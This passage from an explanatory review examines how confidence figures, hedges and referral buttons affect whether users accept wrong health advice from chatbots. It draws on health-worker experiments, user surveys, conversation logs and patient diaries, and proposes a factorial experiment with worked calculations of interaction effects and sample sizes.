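| Story about a fellow ASHA | 53 | −15.0 points | −6.2 points |
| Health department | 11 | 81.4 points | 81.8 points |

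The most popular voice had a negative gap, meaning that workers followed its wrong advice more often than its right advice. The least popular voice had by far the widest gap. A company that chose a voice by user ratings would have picked one of the least safe.

Across both kinds of question, workers accepted 34 of 36 wrong answers in the story version and 2 of 25 in the health department version. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, but the samples behind the table are small, so the exact gaps could easily change in a bigger study.

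In interviews, workers described the story as confirmation from a colleague. The official tone reminded them of their training and made them compare the advice with what they had learned. One said, "I slowed down and compared." This suggests that the benefit would not transfer to consumers. When the woman with asthma reads "According to health department guidelines, rest until morning", she has no training to compare it with, so the official tone might only make her more likely to obey.

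The warning about friendly stories seems more likely to carry over. If the chatbot told her about another person with asthma who rested and felt fine by breakfast, a hedge at the end might do little to reduce the story's appeal. Wadhwa and colleagues did not add hedges or confidence figures to any version, so nobody knows whether the story would outweigh them.

### Checking in ordinary use

Experiments usually require people to judge an answer, whereas in daily life they can skim it and move on. When Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people who use chatbots at least monthly, 947 reported verifying answers some of the time, 14 always and 39 never. About 39% cited the importance of the subject as a reason for double-checking.

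In the survey by Yun and Bickmore, only 12 of 63 chatbot users had cross-checked the health information they got, which looks much less reassuring. Both results can be right, because someone who verifies one answer in fifty still verifies some of the time. Both surveys also depend on what people remember and are willing to admit.

Yun and Bickmore also asked how people check health information from the internet. The most common answer was a health professional, named by 40 of 132 respondents. Only 5 of 214 had used AI to check what they found through search engines and health websites. A way to reach a nurse or doctor would therefore support a habit many people already have, unlike a button offering a second AI opinion.

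Conversation records show people's behaviour directly, so the evidence doesn't depend on what they remember. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of 368,644 replies to a checkable claim or recommendation. But among conversations with at least five replies to such claims or recommendations, the rate was above 70% in the most sceptical tenth. A new signal could therefore raise the average rate of checking mainly by making sceptical users more sceptical.

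The odds that users asked for support rather than carried on were 23% higher after replies that suggested checking the evidence or seeking confirmation than after other replies. For uncertain wording, the increase was 10%. This fits the idea that a warning works better with an instruction, but models may add such suggestions mainly to answers that people would question anyway. The researchers also analysed each feature separately, so their results do not show how much a suggestion adds to the effect of uncertain wording.

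Nearly a third of the answers referred to research, experts or another authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. Some links may be missing from the records, so the true share could be higher. A phrase like "experts agree" with no link can make an answer more convincing without making it easier to verify.

People with a chronic illness may see hundreds of answers between appointments. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 25 patients in China to keep a diary for four weeks. Of the 587 entries that recorded a consultation, 478 involved only LLMs, 80 both LLMs and clinicians, and 29 only clinicians. On most days when patients sought help, the chatbot's signals were therefore the only safeguard. When they did consult a clinician, they usually used an LLM as well.

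One woman asked two chatbots about an ear problem. Both stressed that it could be serious and recommended an immediate examination, so she went to hospital. In effect, she used their agreement as a confidence signal. That worked well here, but two chatbots can miss the same problem. Another patient had a fever that her blood tests could not explain. An LLM gave her a long list of possible causes, and she began ruling them out by herself.

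Patients in Cao and colleagues' study also asked LLMs whether they needed to go back to the doctor. A referral can therefore lose its effect later in the conversation. If the tool tells the woman with asthma to go to hospital and she writes twenty minutes later that she feels slightly better, a casual "that's good news" could keep her at home. The tool should repeat the referral unless new information clearly lowers the risk.

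The diary figures do not describe patients in general, because participants averaged 25 years old, already used LLMs and expected several medical visits that month. The researchers also paid them for each entry that recorded a consultation, which may have encouraged extra consultations. Participants used LLMs heavily even though the researchers repeatedly reminded them that LLMs do not replace professional care.

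### An experiment that would separate the effects

No published experiment appears to have varied all three signals independently in a consumer health tool. Villavicencio and colleagues compared forms of confidence display, and Zhou and colleagues varied only warnings. Warren and colleagues came closest to testing a combination. They showed some people source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence, and initial trust did not differ significantly from when the icons appeared alone. All their medical answers also advised consulting a professional, so they could not measure the effect of a referral.

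A factorial experiment would show what each signal contributes and how the signals affect one another. Each signal is either absent or present, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the tool, and software randomly assigns each participant to one.

| Signal | Absent | Present |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | No figure | A figure that matches the tool's accuracy on similar questions |
| Hedge | The advice alone | The advice and a sentence naming the missing fact |
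| Referral | No route to a person | A button that reaches a nurse, who can see the conversation |

Every version would keep the standard disclaimer, so the disclaimer could not explain any differences between them. Each participant would judge twelve written cases, six with right advice and six with wrong advice. The wrong advice should consist of real mistakes by a current chatbot, shown with the chatbot's confidence at the time, because researchers who invented the mistakes and confidence levels could make the signals look more useful than they are. Participants should also be free to search the web and press the nurse button, as they would be in real use.

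Kim and colleagues' first-person hedges seemed to help even though they appeared at random, probably because they prompted people to check the answers. An extra group could therefore see the same confidence figures shuffled between answers. If shuffled figures worked as well as accurate ones, the benefit would come from prompting people to check, not from the information in the figures.

The main outcome would be the acceptance gap. To find out whether two signals help each other, the researchers would calculate their interaction:

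interaction = gap with both − gap with confidence only − gap with hedge only + gap with neither

Suppose the gap is 20 points with neither signal, 24 with the confidence figure, 28 with the hedge and 29 with both. Separately, the signals add 4 and 8 points, so together they would add 12 if their effects were independent. They add only 9, so the interaction is −3. The figure adds only one point when the hedge is already there, and a company might reasonably leave it out. A positive interaction would mean that each signal makes the other more useful.

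Detecting an interaction between signals takes many more participants than detecting the effect of a single signal. If individual acceptance gaps have a standard deviation of 30 points, a study needs about 1,130 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect of one signal. It needs about 4,500 to detect an interaction of the same size between two signals, and about 18,000 to detect one between all three. Warren and colleagues recruited 5,151 people, so it is realistic to test pairs of signals.

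Written cases cannot show whether people reach a professional, so completed referrals need a second trial in a working product. The denominator must include everyone who needed care, as judged by clinicians who do not know which version each person saw. If researchers counted only users whom the tool had advised to seek care, a version that missed most emergencies could still score well. They should also count people who sought care they did not need:

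referral gap = share of those needing care who got it in time − share of those not needing care who sought it anyway

In the live trial, all eight versions would have to show the emergency panel whenever the system detected a possible emergency. The researchers could vary the referral button only for less urgent problems, such as a cough that needs an appointment within a few days, and they could not deliberately insert wrong advice. Clinicians would have to review conversations quickly enough to contact anyone the tool had put at risk.

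The severe asthma attack can therefore be tested only in the written cases, which are also the right place to test the sentence about the consequences of being wrong. Among participants shown both the confidence figure and the referral, half would see "92% likely to be mild" beside "go to the emergency department", and the other half would see the same screen with the sentence added. The researchers would compare how many in each half decide to go at once.
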